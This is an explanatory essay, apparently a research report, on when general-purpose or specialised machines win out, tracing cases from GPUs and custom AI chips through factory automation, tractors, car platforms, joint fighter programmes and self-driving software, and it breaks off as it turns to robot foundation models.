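Graphics processors began as special hardware for drawing. In the 1990s, gamers bought graphics cards whose circuits performed a few fixed steps in rendering a three-dimensional scene. Every pixel needs much the same arithmetic, so the chips did many small calculations in parallel. Game designers wanted effects that the fixed steps couldn't produce, and from about 2001 chip makers let the designers write short programs to run on each pixel.

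Scientists then discovered that they could run other calculations on these cards by writing them as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia made this workaround unnecessary by releasing CUDA, a system for writing general parallel programs for its chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Gamers had paid for most of the hardware development up to that point, and few customers would have bought a chip just for neural networks in 2007.

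AI later became a far larger market than games. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in fiscal 2023 to $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and has made up more than 80% of the company's total since 2024. That much revenue from one kind of work lets Nvidia afford to specialise again. Since 2017, its data-centre chips have included circuits for multiplying matrices, the calculation that takes up most of a neural network's time.

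Some of Nvidia's largest customers have designed their own AI chips. Google has developed seven generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with the chip company Broadcom since 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from a factory. Broadcom has six such customers, including OpenAI, which has agreed to deploy custom chips drawing 10 gigawatts of power.

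A rough calculation shows why only large buyers design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company could save $10,000 a chip by designing its own, and that the design and its software cost $1 billion. The company would break even at 100,000 chips. If it needed only 5,000, the design and software would cost $200,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to an opinion piece in TechSpot, custom chips are an economic choice rather than a technical one, more than 100 companies have developed their own, and the trend may be near its peak.

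Large buyers also know what they will run. In early 2025 the analyst Ben Bajarin observed in *Understanding Hyperscaler Custom ASIC Strategy* that companies used custom chips mainly for their own work. A company that rents computers to the public can't predict what its customers will want, so it has more reason to stock the chip that most software already supports. But this division is weakening, since Google also rents its custom chips, called TPUs, to outside customers such as Anthropic.

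Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and the largest cloud companies provided about half of its revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. These companies are buying standard chips while also building custom ones. Five of them owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI). Google owned the most, mainly because of its TPUs, while Meta and Microsoft had made far fewer chips of their own than Google or Amazon (Epoch AI).

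Custom chips have grown quickly since then. TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's, equal to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022. These conversions are approximate because they use each chip's peak speed and ignore differences in memory and software. They still show that custom chips have a large minority share, and that Makimoto's standard phase, if there is one, includes a great deal of custom design.

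### General software on special hardware

AI software became more general as AI hardware became more specialised. Developers used to build separate systems to translate text, label photographs and answer questions, but one foundation model can now do all three. The chip performs much the same matrix arithmetic for each task, so every new use of the model adds to demand for that kind of calculation. Eventually there is enough demand to pay for a chip that does little else.

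Phones developed in the same way. Their owners can install almost any program, and because one design sells in such large numbers, Apple could afford custom processors for the iPhone and iPad. Makimoto credits these processors with high performance at low power. Specialised chips have also spread to more routine work in data centres. Asia Times describes a Meta chip called Vistara that runs no AI models. It lets servers reuse old memory for work that can tolerate a delay, and Meta estimates that this saves a quarter of the servers it would otherwise have needed.

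The 4004 is a counterexample, because the hardware became general while the products built on it kept fixed functions. In all these cases, companies specialise whichever layer has enough volume to repay the design cost, and buy or share the rest. Nothing in the history of computing suggests that a general model needs a general-purpose body. A robot foundation model could therefore lead to more specialised robots, since the makers of dedicated machines can share it too.

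Some special devices survived competition from general ones. Photographers still buy cameras with large sensors and interchangeable lenses because a bigger lens collects more light, and a pocket-sized phone has no room for one. Two American companies were still making dedicated word processors in 2009, according to Encyclopedia.pub. One of them, AlphaSmart, sold schools a cheap keyboard with a small screen that ran for hundreds of hours on ordinary batteries.

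Rules keep other special-purpose devices in use. Pilots who fly by instruments use navigation devices that aviation authorities have approved for the purpose, even if their phones show the same position. Students still buy calculators, more than fifty years after Busicom's order, because many examiners ban phones. The examiners want a device that can't send messages or look up answers, and installing a calculator app on a phone doesn't remove those abilities.

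## Why did flexible automation spread slowly in factories?

A machine that makes a single part is worth designing only for a company that needs a great many copies of that part, just as a custom chip is worth designing only for a company that needs a great many chips. Carmakers needed enough parts, so after the Second World War they filled their engine plants with transfer lines. A transfer line is a row of machines, each designed for one operation on one part, with a mechanism that moves every part along to the next machine. *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)* (Ball, 2015) describes one at General Motors' Hydra-matic division that turned raw castings into finished transmission cases. It was 420 feet long, with 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools. If each station took a minute (an invented figure), a case would spend nearly an hour on the line, but a finished one would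 come off every minute.

Fixed automation is fast because every station repeats one operation, and it is cheap per part if the line runs for years. Managers could also justify it easily. *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (GilPress, 2013) quotes the historian David Hounshell on the rule Ford set for its new Automation Department. A device had to cost less than $3,000 and pay for itself within a year, so in practice it had to replace at least one worker. Under that rule, engineers got no credit for a machine that might do another job in five years.

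A transfer line makes only the part it was designed for. When American carmakers began to compete on engine power in the 1950s, they found that their lines couldn't accommodate even minor design changes. Builders responded with lines made of standard modules, but much of the equipment was still specific to one product. Honda's *Transfer Lines for Modular Components / 1981* describes the dies, jigs and machinery for parts such as cylinder heads as a largely model-specific investment.

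Most factories made far fewer of each product than Ford did. *Programmable Automation Technologies*, a 1984 chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, put mass production at about 20% of the metal parts made in the United States and batch production at 75%. M. E. Merchant, the engineer who popularised the 75% figure, told OTA that he had lost track of the original reference but still thought it a good rough estimate. If he was roughly right, most parts came from shops that couldn't justify a dedicated machine, and flexible machines should have found a large market there.

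### Numerical control and the Unimate

A machinist at an ordinary lathe or milling machine guides the cut by hand. With numerical control, a programmer writes out the cutting path beforehand and punches it into a tape, and motors move the tool along that path. The same machine can cut a different shape from a different tape. The US military paid to develop numerical control because aircraft needed parts too intricate to cut reliably by hand, and it required its main aerospace contractors to use the new tools.

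Numerical control let one machine make many different movements, but each part still needed its own program and often its own fixture. Most machines also needed an operator to watch for worn tools and misplaced clamps. By 1983 only 4.7% of American machine tools had numerical control, up from 2% in 1978, according to OTA's companion chapter, *Programmable Automation Industries*. These percentages understate its importance, because factories keep old machines for decades and use the new ones more. Numerically controlled tools made up nearly 35% of the value of machine tools shipped in 1982, and some experts thought they made as many as half the parts in machine shops. Even so, numerical control had spread much more slowly than most observers expected.

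The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) attributed the slow spread partly to price. A numerically controlled tool cost $80,000 to $150,000 or more, while a conventional one cost $10,000 to $30,000. OTA also noted that some users needed two years to train a programmer, and that the standard programming language, developed for aircraft parts, was too complicated for most people outside that industry. Small shops made many of the short runs that suited numerical control, but they were the least able to pay for the tools and training.

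In the late 1970s, American toolmakers didn't try very hard to sell to small firms, because large customers kept them busy and small ones seemed unreliable. Japanese makers, encouraged by their government, sold about two-thirds of their numerically controlled tools at home to small and medium-sized firms, then used the same simple machines to enter the American market. Some of the delay in the United States therefore came from what sellers chose to offer rather than from a lack of demand for flexibility.

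The first robot arm had a similar start. In 1954 George Devol applied for a patent on a machine he described as "more or less general purpose" (Tedium, 2018), and his business partner Joseph Engelberger sold it as the Unimate. In 1961 GM used one to unload a die-casting press in Trenton, New Jersey. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* records it as the first on any assembly line. The robot weighed 4,000 pounds and cost $25,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans*.

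Early robots could repeat a path a worker had taught them, but most couldn't sense where a part was. They usually needed a gripper made for the application. They worked at about the speed of a person, considerably slower than dedicated equipment for moving parts. They suited jobs that had predictable motions and that people disliked because of heat, fumes or monotony. Unimation, which made the Unimate, had sold only 200 robots by 1970.

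Robot sales picked up in the late 1970s because demand for particular car models was so volatile that fixed equipment went out of date before it wore out. By late 1980 Unimation had installed 3,200 robots, nearly half of them for spot welding. Carmakers did use the robots' flexibility, but mostly to reprogram welding robots for new body styles rather than to give them other tasks.

The companies selling robots lost money. One industry participant put sales in 1982 at about $200 million and costs at about $500 million. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) attributed the losses partly to the support, engineering and special tooling that each customer needed. It also noted that some buyers had abandoned their robots, which rarely happened with other programmable equipment.

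### The controller that spread quickly

One flexible technology did spread quickly. Transfer lines in the 1960s used relays to control the sequence of operations. Technicians wired these electrically operated switches together in cabinets so that, for example, a drill would start only after a clamp had closed. Changing the sequence meant rewiring the cabinet, and the relays often failed. Hydra-matic estimated that a stoppage on one line cost $1,600 a minute.

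In 1968 the division's engineers wrote a specification for a "standard machine controller" to replace the relays. They wanted a modular electronic unit with at least 32 inputs and 16 outputs. It had to tolerate vibration and nearby high voltages, keep its program through a 12-hour power cut, and be easy to reprogram. The next year three companies delivered prototypes, which were among the first programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

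All three met the specification, but the factory's staff came to prefer the one from Modicon, a new company. Modicon's used ladder logic, which resembles the relay diagrams that plant electricians already knew how to read. The other two needed programs written in Boolean logic. To change the program on the one from DEC, a computer company, the factory had to send it back for a new memory board, which took about a week.

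Ball reports GM's early results, which came mostly from the DEC unit. Relay controls had averaged 26 failures a month for every 100 machine inputs, and GM projected 8 with the new controller. Electrical maintenance fell by half. The first PLCs cost $3,500 to $7,000, according to Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs*. Downtime cost $1,600 a minute, so even the most expensive PLC would pay for itself by preventing less than five minutes of it. Plant managers distrusted computers, which typically cost $200,000 to install and took months to program, and PLC sellers were careful never to use the word "computer". Yearly PLC sales grew from nothing to over $1 billion in little more than a decade.

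A factory could replace its relay cabinets with a PLC without changing the drills, fixtures or conveyors, and its own electricians could program the PLC. One design suited thousands of different machines because their controllers all did much the same job of reading switches, waiting, and turning motors on or off. But GM had bought this general controller to make its fixed automation more reliable, and the transfer line still made only one type of transmission case.

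### Flexible machines used as fixed ones

A flexible manufacturing system joins several computer-controlled machine tools with automatic carriers, so that different parts can take different routes through the same equipment. It suits output of roughly 10 to 50 parts an hour, too many for a single machine and too few for a transfer line. Many owners used very little of this flexibility. OTA found that some systems made only three or four parts of nearly the same shape. One expert it consulted said a system had to be able to make at least 20 to 25 different parts to count as flexible.

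*Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School, compared American and Japanese owners of flexible automation systems. It covered 35 systems in the United States and 60 in Japan, more than half of those installed in the two countries.

| Average per system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7 | 6 |
| Types of part made | 10 | 93 |
| New types of part added each year | 1 | 22 |
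| Yearly output of each type | 1,727 | 258 |
| Use of available time over two shifts | 52% | 84% |
| Years to develop the system | 2.5 to 3 | 1.25 to 1.75 |

Multiplying the number of part types by the annual output per type gives about 17,000 parts a year for an American system and 24,000 for a Japanese one. The Japanese system also made nine times as many types. Jaikumar judged the parts comparable in size and complexity, and the machines were similar, so he looked for the explanation in management.

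He argued that American companies ran their flexible systems as if they were more machines for high-volume production. Developing a system took them about 25,000 hours of work, compared with 6,000 in Japan. Once it ran reliably, the engineers moved to other projects, and the people left in charge were reluctant to change anything. Engineers made up 8% of the workforce in the American companies and more than 40% in the Japanese ones. Fewer than a quarter of the American companies' workers had training on computer-controlled machines, while everyone in the Japanese companies did.

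This caution also has a financial reason. Each new part needs a program, perhaps a fixture, and trial runs during which an expensive system earns no revenue. A manager judged on this month's output will prefer to keep making the ten parts that already work.

A plant can have good reason to make only a few different parts on a flexible system. *Flexibility Ratios and Manufacturing Strategy* (1994), a study of modernising factories, found that plants with a clearer strategic focus scheduled fewer different parts on their new flexible systems, whether the focus was cost, quality or something else. Such a plant may want a system it can keep using after a product is redesigned, even if it never intends to make 93 different parts on it. But this is a weak defence of the American owners in Jaikumar's study, because their systems were also idle for nearly half of the two shifts.

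Forecasters at the time mostly did not expect flexible automation to spread slowly. *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* (1987) surveyed 253 facilities that used such systems, found rapid growth everywhere except Eastern Europe, and predicted that factory-of-the-future concepts would soon be widespread. Flexible machining eventually reached the engine plants. WardsAuto reports that some carmakers have almost completely replaced transfer lines with large groups of computer-controlled machines, although critics consider these less precise and quicker to wear. Many newer systems combine the two approaches, giving up some flexibility to save money.

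GM's own attempt to automate its factories went badly. In the 1980s, under chairman Roger Smith, the company spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants, equipment and models, and set up a robot maker, GMF Robotics, with the Japanese firm Fanuc. Its Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. The following year, The Wall Street Journal reported that the plant's painting robots were spraying one another instead of the cars, and that it was producing little more than half of its intended 60 cars an hour.

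In 1984, OTA heard that senior managers at several companies were demanding automation before anyone had identified a use for it. Meanwhile, GM was running a much less automated plant in California jointly with Toyota. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, calculated that the plant needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's older plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Framingham also had few robots, so the comparison can't show whether robots were worth buying, but it does suggest how much GM could have gained from reorganising the work first.

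### The cost of everything around the arm

At a Massachusetts factory that OTA visited, a welder used a robot to join the frames of shoemaking machines. He clamped the first frame to a table, moved the arm to the start and end of each of about a dozen welds, and recorded the positions. The robot could then weld any identical frame that he clamped in the same place. It couldn't sense when a frame was out of position, so the factory had to buy clamps and a table, separately from the robot, to hold each frame in place.

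According to OTA figures from the early 1980s, the basic robot made up between 40% and 67% of the price of an installed system, depending on the application, so the whole system cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the robot. One industry participant estimated that the mechanical arm accounted for a quarter of the total, controls and software for half, and tooling and other equipment for the remaining quarter. Suppliers today quote higher multiples, of three to six, perhaps because arms have become cheaper relative to engineers' time. But the sources also disagree about what to count as the robot, so the trend is uncertain.

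An owner who moves the arm to an unrelated job has to pay for most of this again, and loses production during the changeover. If the arm is a quarter of the cost of a cell, reusing it saves at most a quarter of the cost of a new one, so the owner will usually leave it where it is for as long as the first job lasts. The arm itself could do other work, but the money spent on fitting it to one job has made it task-specific.

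### Two easier arms and a rebuilt warehouse

Two companies tried to sell robots that a small factory could set up by itself. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum, founded Rethink Robotics, which launched Baxter in 2012. Baxter had two arms, cameras and a screen that showed eyes, and a worker taught it a job by moving its arms. Springs in the joints softened any collision, so Baxter could work beside people without a fence. The Danish company Universal Robots had been selling a simpler product since 2008, a single light arm that workers could teach by hand or program on a tablet.

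| | Baxter | Universal Robots' UR5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, around 2012 | $22,000 | About $35,000 |
| Precision | Within about 5 mm | Returns to a taught point within 0.1 mm |
| Speed with a load | About 0.6 m a second | About 1 m a second |
| Sales | Below the company's expectations | About 25,000 arms of all sizes by 2018 |

The two precision figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is too large for that to matter. Baxter's springs made it gentle but imprecise. It could move items between a conveyor and a box, but it was a poor choice for loading a machine tool or inserting a part into a tight fixture, which are common jobs in the small factories it was meant for. Customers who needed such work saved nothing by buying the cheaper robot. Many Baxters went to university laboratories instead of factories.

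Rethink released a more precise one-armed robot, Sawyer, in 2015, when Universal Robots was already well established. Rethink closed in October 2018, and its chief executive told the Boston Globe that sales had disappointed and a planned sale of the company had fallen through. Better financing might have kept it going, so its closure can't be blamed on poor precision alone. Universal Robots was less ambitious about replacing integrators, selling an arm that was easier to program and letting other companies supply the grippers, cameras and finished cells. Its success is evidence that customers will pay for easier integration, though most of them still had to buy some integration services.

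Kiva Systems took the opposite approach and made the robot's job smaller. Its founder, Mick Mountz, had worked at Webvan, an online grocer that went bankrupt in 2001, and had seen how expensive it was to collect items for each order. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes Kiva's system. A low, wheeled robot drives under a portable set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a person, who takes out the item. The robot therefore doesn't have to recognise or pick up products, and it finds its way by reading coded stickers on the floor.

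Kiva's customers had to rearrange their buildings around the robots, with portable shelves, a marked floor and an area that people stayed out of, so the robots never had to deal with an unfamiliar object. They carried shelves of toothpaste the same way as shelves of printer ink, which let Kiva sell one design to retailers as different as Staples and Walgreens. Workers no longer had to walk between shelves and could pick several times as many items an hour. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012 and later stopped supplying the robots to other companies, which left Amazon's competitors looking for a replacement.

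## What pushed vehicles toward shared platforms, and where did that fail?

A factory robot needs a work cell built around it, but a car runs on existing public roads. Vehicle makers could therefore sell one design to many kinds of buyer without an integration project for each. They also needed large sales to recover the high cost of designing and tooling up for a new vehicle. Shared platforms have worked well for tractors and fairly well for cars, but badly for combat aircraft. Several companies are now trying the same approach with driving software.

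### From the Model T to the Farmall

Ford built more than 15 million Model Ts between 1908 and 1927, and many owners used them as more than cars. Farmers jacked up a back wheel and ran a belt from it to a saw or a pump. Other companies sold kits that turned the car into a truck, with a longer frame and a heavier axle, or into a crude tractor, with big steel wheels and lower gearing. The kits were cheap because the buyer already owned the engine. But an engine pulling a plough works hard at walking pace, with little air passing through the radiator, so converted cars tended to overheat.

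In 1917 Ford began selling a purpose-built machine for each job: the Model TT, a truck chassis with a stronger frame, and the Fordson tractor. Demand for each had become large enough to cover the cost of designing it separately.

The Fordson was small and could pull the ploughs and harrows that farmers already had. During the recession of 1921 Ford cut the tractor's price from $785 to $620 and then to $395, and most rival makers eventually went out of business, according to Living History Farm's *Ford Tractors*. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) reports that Fordsons made up 75% of American tractor sales by the early 1920s.

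Farmers who grew corn mostly kept their horses. They weeded corn by driving between the rows, but the Fordson sat too low to do this without damaging the crop. A 1922 study that Gross quotes found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for common grains, but only 38% for row crops. A corn farm with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining jobs, while five or six could work the entire farm without one. A Fordson therefore replaced two horses at most, and sometimes none, so even a very low price didn't make it worth buying. A robot that can do most but not all of a worker's tasks may have the same problem.

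International Harvester, a competitor of Ford's, first tried a motor cultivator for weeding, which it patented in 1916. The machine was too specialised and expensive for most farmers, according to Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery. Cultivating tractors were also too light for heavy work, so their owners needed a second tractor. Gas Engine Magazine's *The Tractor That Changed Farming* explains that small farms couldn't afford two and mostly kept a team of horses.

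The company's engineers experimented with the cultivator, using it to push or pull almost every implement then in use, and applied what they learned to the Farmall. This tractor had high clearance, wheels that the farmer could set to different widths, a belt pulley for stationary machinery and a motor-driven shaft to power implements. International Harvester made 214 prototypes in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. Competitors soon copied it. Gross used serial numbers to count the output of the four most important makers:

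| Tractors made | Fixed-tread, like the Fordson | General-purpose, like the Farmall |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1930 | 759,000 | 146,000 |
| 1931–1940 | 167,000 | 816,000 |

Tractors spread in the same order. In the late 1920s, ownership grew faster in counties with more of their farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s this pattern reversed. Mechanical corn harvesters arrived at about the same time, so the reversal can't be attributed to the Farmall's design alone. Farmers in the Dakotas bought tractors early despite very high rates of mortgage foreclosure, which is evidence against other historians' view that a shortage of credit caused the delay in the Corn Belt.

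The general tractor came late, considering how many farmers could have used one. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding it, and it survived on money that the firm's president had set aside. Farm Collector's *Something New in Tractors* cites an industry insider who recalled "distrust and wholesale opposition" to it, some from within the company. Gross's explanation for the delay is that the developer of a general machine has too little incentive to invest, because it pays for the research but shares the benefits with the companies that make implements for the machine. He estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn counties as in wheat counties, the Midwest would have had about 26% more of them in 1930.

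Even the Farmall was general-purpose only with specialised tools attached. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes a typical general-purpose tractor of about 1940 as little more than an engine on wheels, with a seat and a hitch. The farmer switched tasks by changing the implement behind it and didn't need an integrator.

### Shared car platforms

A carmaker's platform is mainly the parts that buyers don't see, such as the floor, suspension, steering and engine mounts. Several models can share these parts and still have different bodies and interiors. The shared parts take a lot of engineering because they affect how the car handles and how well it survives a crash. Customers don't adapt the platform, so it is general only for the manufacturer.

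In the 1990s Volkswagen set out to reduce its platforms from 16 to four. By about 2000 one of them was the basis for the Volkswagen Golf and New Beetle, the Audi A3 and TT, the Škoda Octavia and the SEAT León. In 2012 the company introduced MQB, a modular system that fixes the distance from the pedals to the front axle and lets engineers vary most other dimensions. Volkswagen expected MQB to cut unit costs and one-off costs by 20% each, and engineering hours per vehicle by 30%.

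Those were the company's own forecasts, and it is hard to tell from its accounts whether they came true. In 2014 the Volkswagen brand's profit margin was still below 3%, and its chief executive ordered a further €5 billion a year in savings. But MQB was expensive to introduce and Volkswagen had high labour costs, so the margin is a poor measure of how much money platform sharing saved.

Carmakers lost sales when their models shared parts that buyers could see. In 1983 the cover of Fortune showed four General Motors cars, each from a different brand, that were hard to tell apart. GM had also based a Cadillac, the Cimarron, on the small Chevrolet Cavalier. The Cimarron was much more expensive than the Cavalier and sold poorly. Volkswagen gave its models more distinct bodies, but a buyer could still get much of a Golf's engineering in a cheaper Škoda.

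A faulty shared part can also affect several brands at once. In 2013 Volkswagen recalled about 1.6 million vehicles because the oil in a seven-speed gearbox could cause an electrical failure. Two years later it admitted that about 11 million cars had software designed to cheat emissions tests. The cheating was deliberate, but the software was in so many cars because several brands shared a family of diesel engines.

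### One fighter for three services

Combat aircraft look like good candidates for a shared design because they are very expensive to develop and governments buy few of them. The break-even formula favours adapting a general design at low volumes. So the US armed services have tried many times to share an aircraft, through what they call joint programmes.

In *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?* (2013), Mark Lorell and six colleagues at the research organisation RAND reviewed 11 joint fighter programmes from 1962 to 1996. Seven never got past the proposal stage. The Navy withdrew from the F-111 after four years of joint development, unhappy with its weight, cost and performance, and launched the F-14 instead. None of the 11 programmes provided usable cost data for a fully joint fighter, so the researchers compared the later F-35 and three other joint aircraft with four single-service aircraft.

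| | Joint | Single-service |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | F-35 fighter, V-22 tilt-rotor, E-8 surveillance aircraft, T-6A trainer | F-22 and F/A-18E/F fighters, C-17 transport, T-45 trainer |
| Average cost growth after nine years | 65% | 24% |
| Range | 40% to 97% | −2% to 48% |

Cost growth here means the rise in development and production costs since the start of full-scale development, after adjusting for inflation and the number ordered.

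The researchers then calculated how much a joint programme could save in the ideal case, where two services buy equal numbers of an identical aircraft. The services would pay for development once instead of twice, a saving of 50%. Production would cost 13% less, because unit costs typically fall by about that much when output doubles. Development makes up about a fifth of a typical programme's cost and production the rest, so the total saving is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.8, or about 20%.

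If two separate programmes were budgeted at $100 billion in total, a joint one would therefore be budgeted at about $80 billion. After nine years of average cost growth, the separate programmes would cost about $123 billion and the joint one $131 billion, or 6% more. To close that gap, the joint aircraft would have to be 10.3% cheaper to operate, but RAND estimated that two services could save at most 2.9%.

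RAND attributes much of the extra cost growth to merging the services' requirements. For the F-35, the Air Force wanted a light, cheap fighter, the Navy a large, long-range one with two engines, and the Marine Corps one that could land vertically. A carrier aircraft needs a stronger frame and landing gear, which typically added 2,000 to 3,000 pounds to an Air Force design. Engineers could make every version carry the extra weight, or let the versions diverge and give up the savings from common parts.

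The F-35's planners aimed for 80% commonality between the versions. Measured by airframe weight, commonality fell from about 45–70% in 2001 to 27–43% by 2008. An earlier joint programme, intended to build one fully common fighter, led to the F-16 and the F/A-18, which had nothing in common.

By RAND's estimate, the F-35's projected lifetime cost in 2001 was 16% lower than that of three separate fighters. By 2010, it was 37% to 65% higher, depending on how running costs grew. Nobody built the three separate fighters, so RAND assumed their costs would have grown like the F-22's.

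Stanley Horowitz of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, disputed part of this explanation (Horowitz (2016), in *Discussion*). A 2009 review had found that redesign added 26% to the F-35's average unit cost, and he thought sharing was partly responsible for that increase. But errors in the original budget, including wrong labour rates and a low weight estimate, had added another 23%. He concluded that sharing did not cause most of the cost growth, and his institute's cost model didn't show the F-35 to be unusually expensive for the kind of aircraft it was. RAND's researchers didn't claim that sharing caused most of the growth either. The averages are also rough, because each group contained only four aircraft. The evidence that joint programmes failed to save money is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of the overrun sharing caused.

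From press reports, the researchers also estimated that a fighter type has a 2.2% chance of being out of service across the whole fleet at any given time because of a common defect. Having two types with unrelated faults would lower the chance of a total outage to about 0.05%, but raise the chance that at least one type is out of service to about 4.4%.

### Three ways to sell driving software

Driving software can spread development costs further than a shared chassis can, because copying software costs almost nothing. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all rely on this, but they differ in who pays for the cars.

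| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Taxi rides | Cars, a driving subscription and taxi rides | A driving model for other companies' cars |
| Main expense of growing | Cars, depots and testing in each area | Little per subscriber, but older cars may need new computers | Fitting the model to each carmaker's hardware |
| Who watches the road | Nobody in the car | The owner; in its taxis, it depends on the city | The driver, or a safety operator in London |

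Alphabet's Waymo opens its service one area at a time, within limits on where its cars may drive. It reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and added nearly 250 square miles across five areas the following month (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). For years it relied mainly on a modified Jaguar, but it now also has about 300 of a cheaper model, the Ojai, in service, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Waymo earns fares without drivers, but it has to pay for each expansion before that expansion brings in any fares.

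Tesla's customers buy their cars and can subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier (Su (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*). The business is not yet paying for Tesla's work on AI and humanoid robots, since operating income fell 56% as spending on them rose (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*).

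Selling the cars first also commits Tesla to hardware it can't easily change. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company has promised owners an unsupervised version in 2027, but that on its October earnings call it skipped a shareholder question about upgrading cars that have an older computer.

Tesla has to open its own driverless taxi service city by city, much as Waymo did, even though its software is already in cars all over the country. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, the taxis run within mapped boundaries in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with a supervising driver.

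Wayve, a London company that makes no cars, says its AI Driver can work in new cities because it needs no high-definition maps. In September Mercedes-Benz agreed to put the system into production cars within two years, Wayve's third such deal in nine months (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis had invested in Wayve in February, at a valuation of $8.6 billion (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). Because some of Wayve's prospective customers are also its investors, the deals are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by unconnected carmakers would be.

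None of Wayve's announced products is driverless yet. The Mercedes system is driver assistance, and the London taxi rides that Wayve launched with Uber in September are supervised (Wayve, 2026). The taxis are Ford Mustang Mach-Es with a driver still on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*).

Mercedes already sells a much narrower system, Drive Pilot, that lets the driver stop watching the road. According to Popa, it works in Germany only in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle, at up to 95 km/h and above 4°C. Wayve's model will work on city streets and motorways, but the driver will have to keep watching the road, so a buyer who wants to read on the motorway still needs Drive Pilot.

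As taxi services grow, their owners have started to specialise their vehicles. Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, so it can do little except carry passengers under software control. It went on sale in November for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software (Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). At that rate, the software fees equal the price of the car after a little over eight years.

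### Data from cars that people already wanted

People bought cars for a century before any car could drive itself. Owners pay for the vehicle and the fuel, and they do the driving. A carmaker that adds cameras and a data connection can record skilled people doing the task it wants to automate, without paying them. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars.

If each of Tesla's subscribers used the system for only ten minutes a day (an invented figure), they would produce 290,000 hours of driving daily, more than the 270,000 hours in the largest collection of robot data mentioned earlier. Much of the driving would be uneventful and of little use for training, but Tesla can pick out the unusual moments.

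Even so, having more data hasn't put Tesla in the lead. Waymo can't collect data from customers' cars, so it had to buy vehicles and pay people to test them. Yet it has driven more than 200 million autonomous miles, while Tesla reported 10 million for its taxis in December (Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla didn't say whether its total includes supervised driving. Owners' data seems to help a company build a system that handles most roads, but it doesn't replace the testing needed to remove the driver.

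A household has no similar reason to buy a robot that can't yet work by itself. Few people would buy a humanoid that they had to operate by remote control to fold their laundry, so developers usually have to pay operators to produce the data. Factories already own millions of robot arms, but an arm that repeats one program all day records almost the same movement each time.

### Where a robot is harder to share than a vehicle

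The shared designs worked best where engineers could confine the differences between uses to a part that was easy to change. On a tractor this was the implement, and on a car it was the body and interior. The differences between the fighters affected the airframe, so each service's requirements raised costs for the others. A robot arm's gripper is like a tractor's implement, but a new job may also require different strength, reach or sensing, which are expensive to change.

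Control is also more uniform across cars than across robots. Driving software outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands, which mean roughly the same thing in a Ford and a Mercedes. Robot hands and grippers have no common set of commands. Lanes, signs and traffic laws are similar across a whole country, whereas no authority standardises kitchens or the contents of warehouse boxes.

A car also succeeds by touching nothing except the road, while a robot that handles objects must make contact and cope with weight, friction and softness, which a camera can't measure directly. A driving model that works in a new city is still doing the same task, so its success there is weak evidence that a robot model trained to pack boxes can load a machine tool.

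Robots have one advantage over cars, because their developers can often start with tasks where mistakes do little harm. A robot that drops a box behind a fence can usually try again, while a car that makes a mistake at motorway speed may not be able to.

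## How does one model control many robots?

Robot arms and grippers don't share a set of commands, so a robot foundation model converts each robot's camera images, joint positions and movements into a common numerical form.

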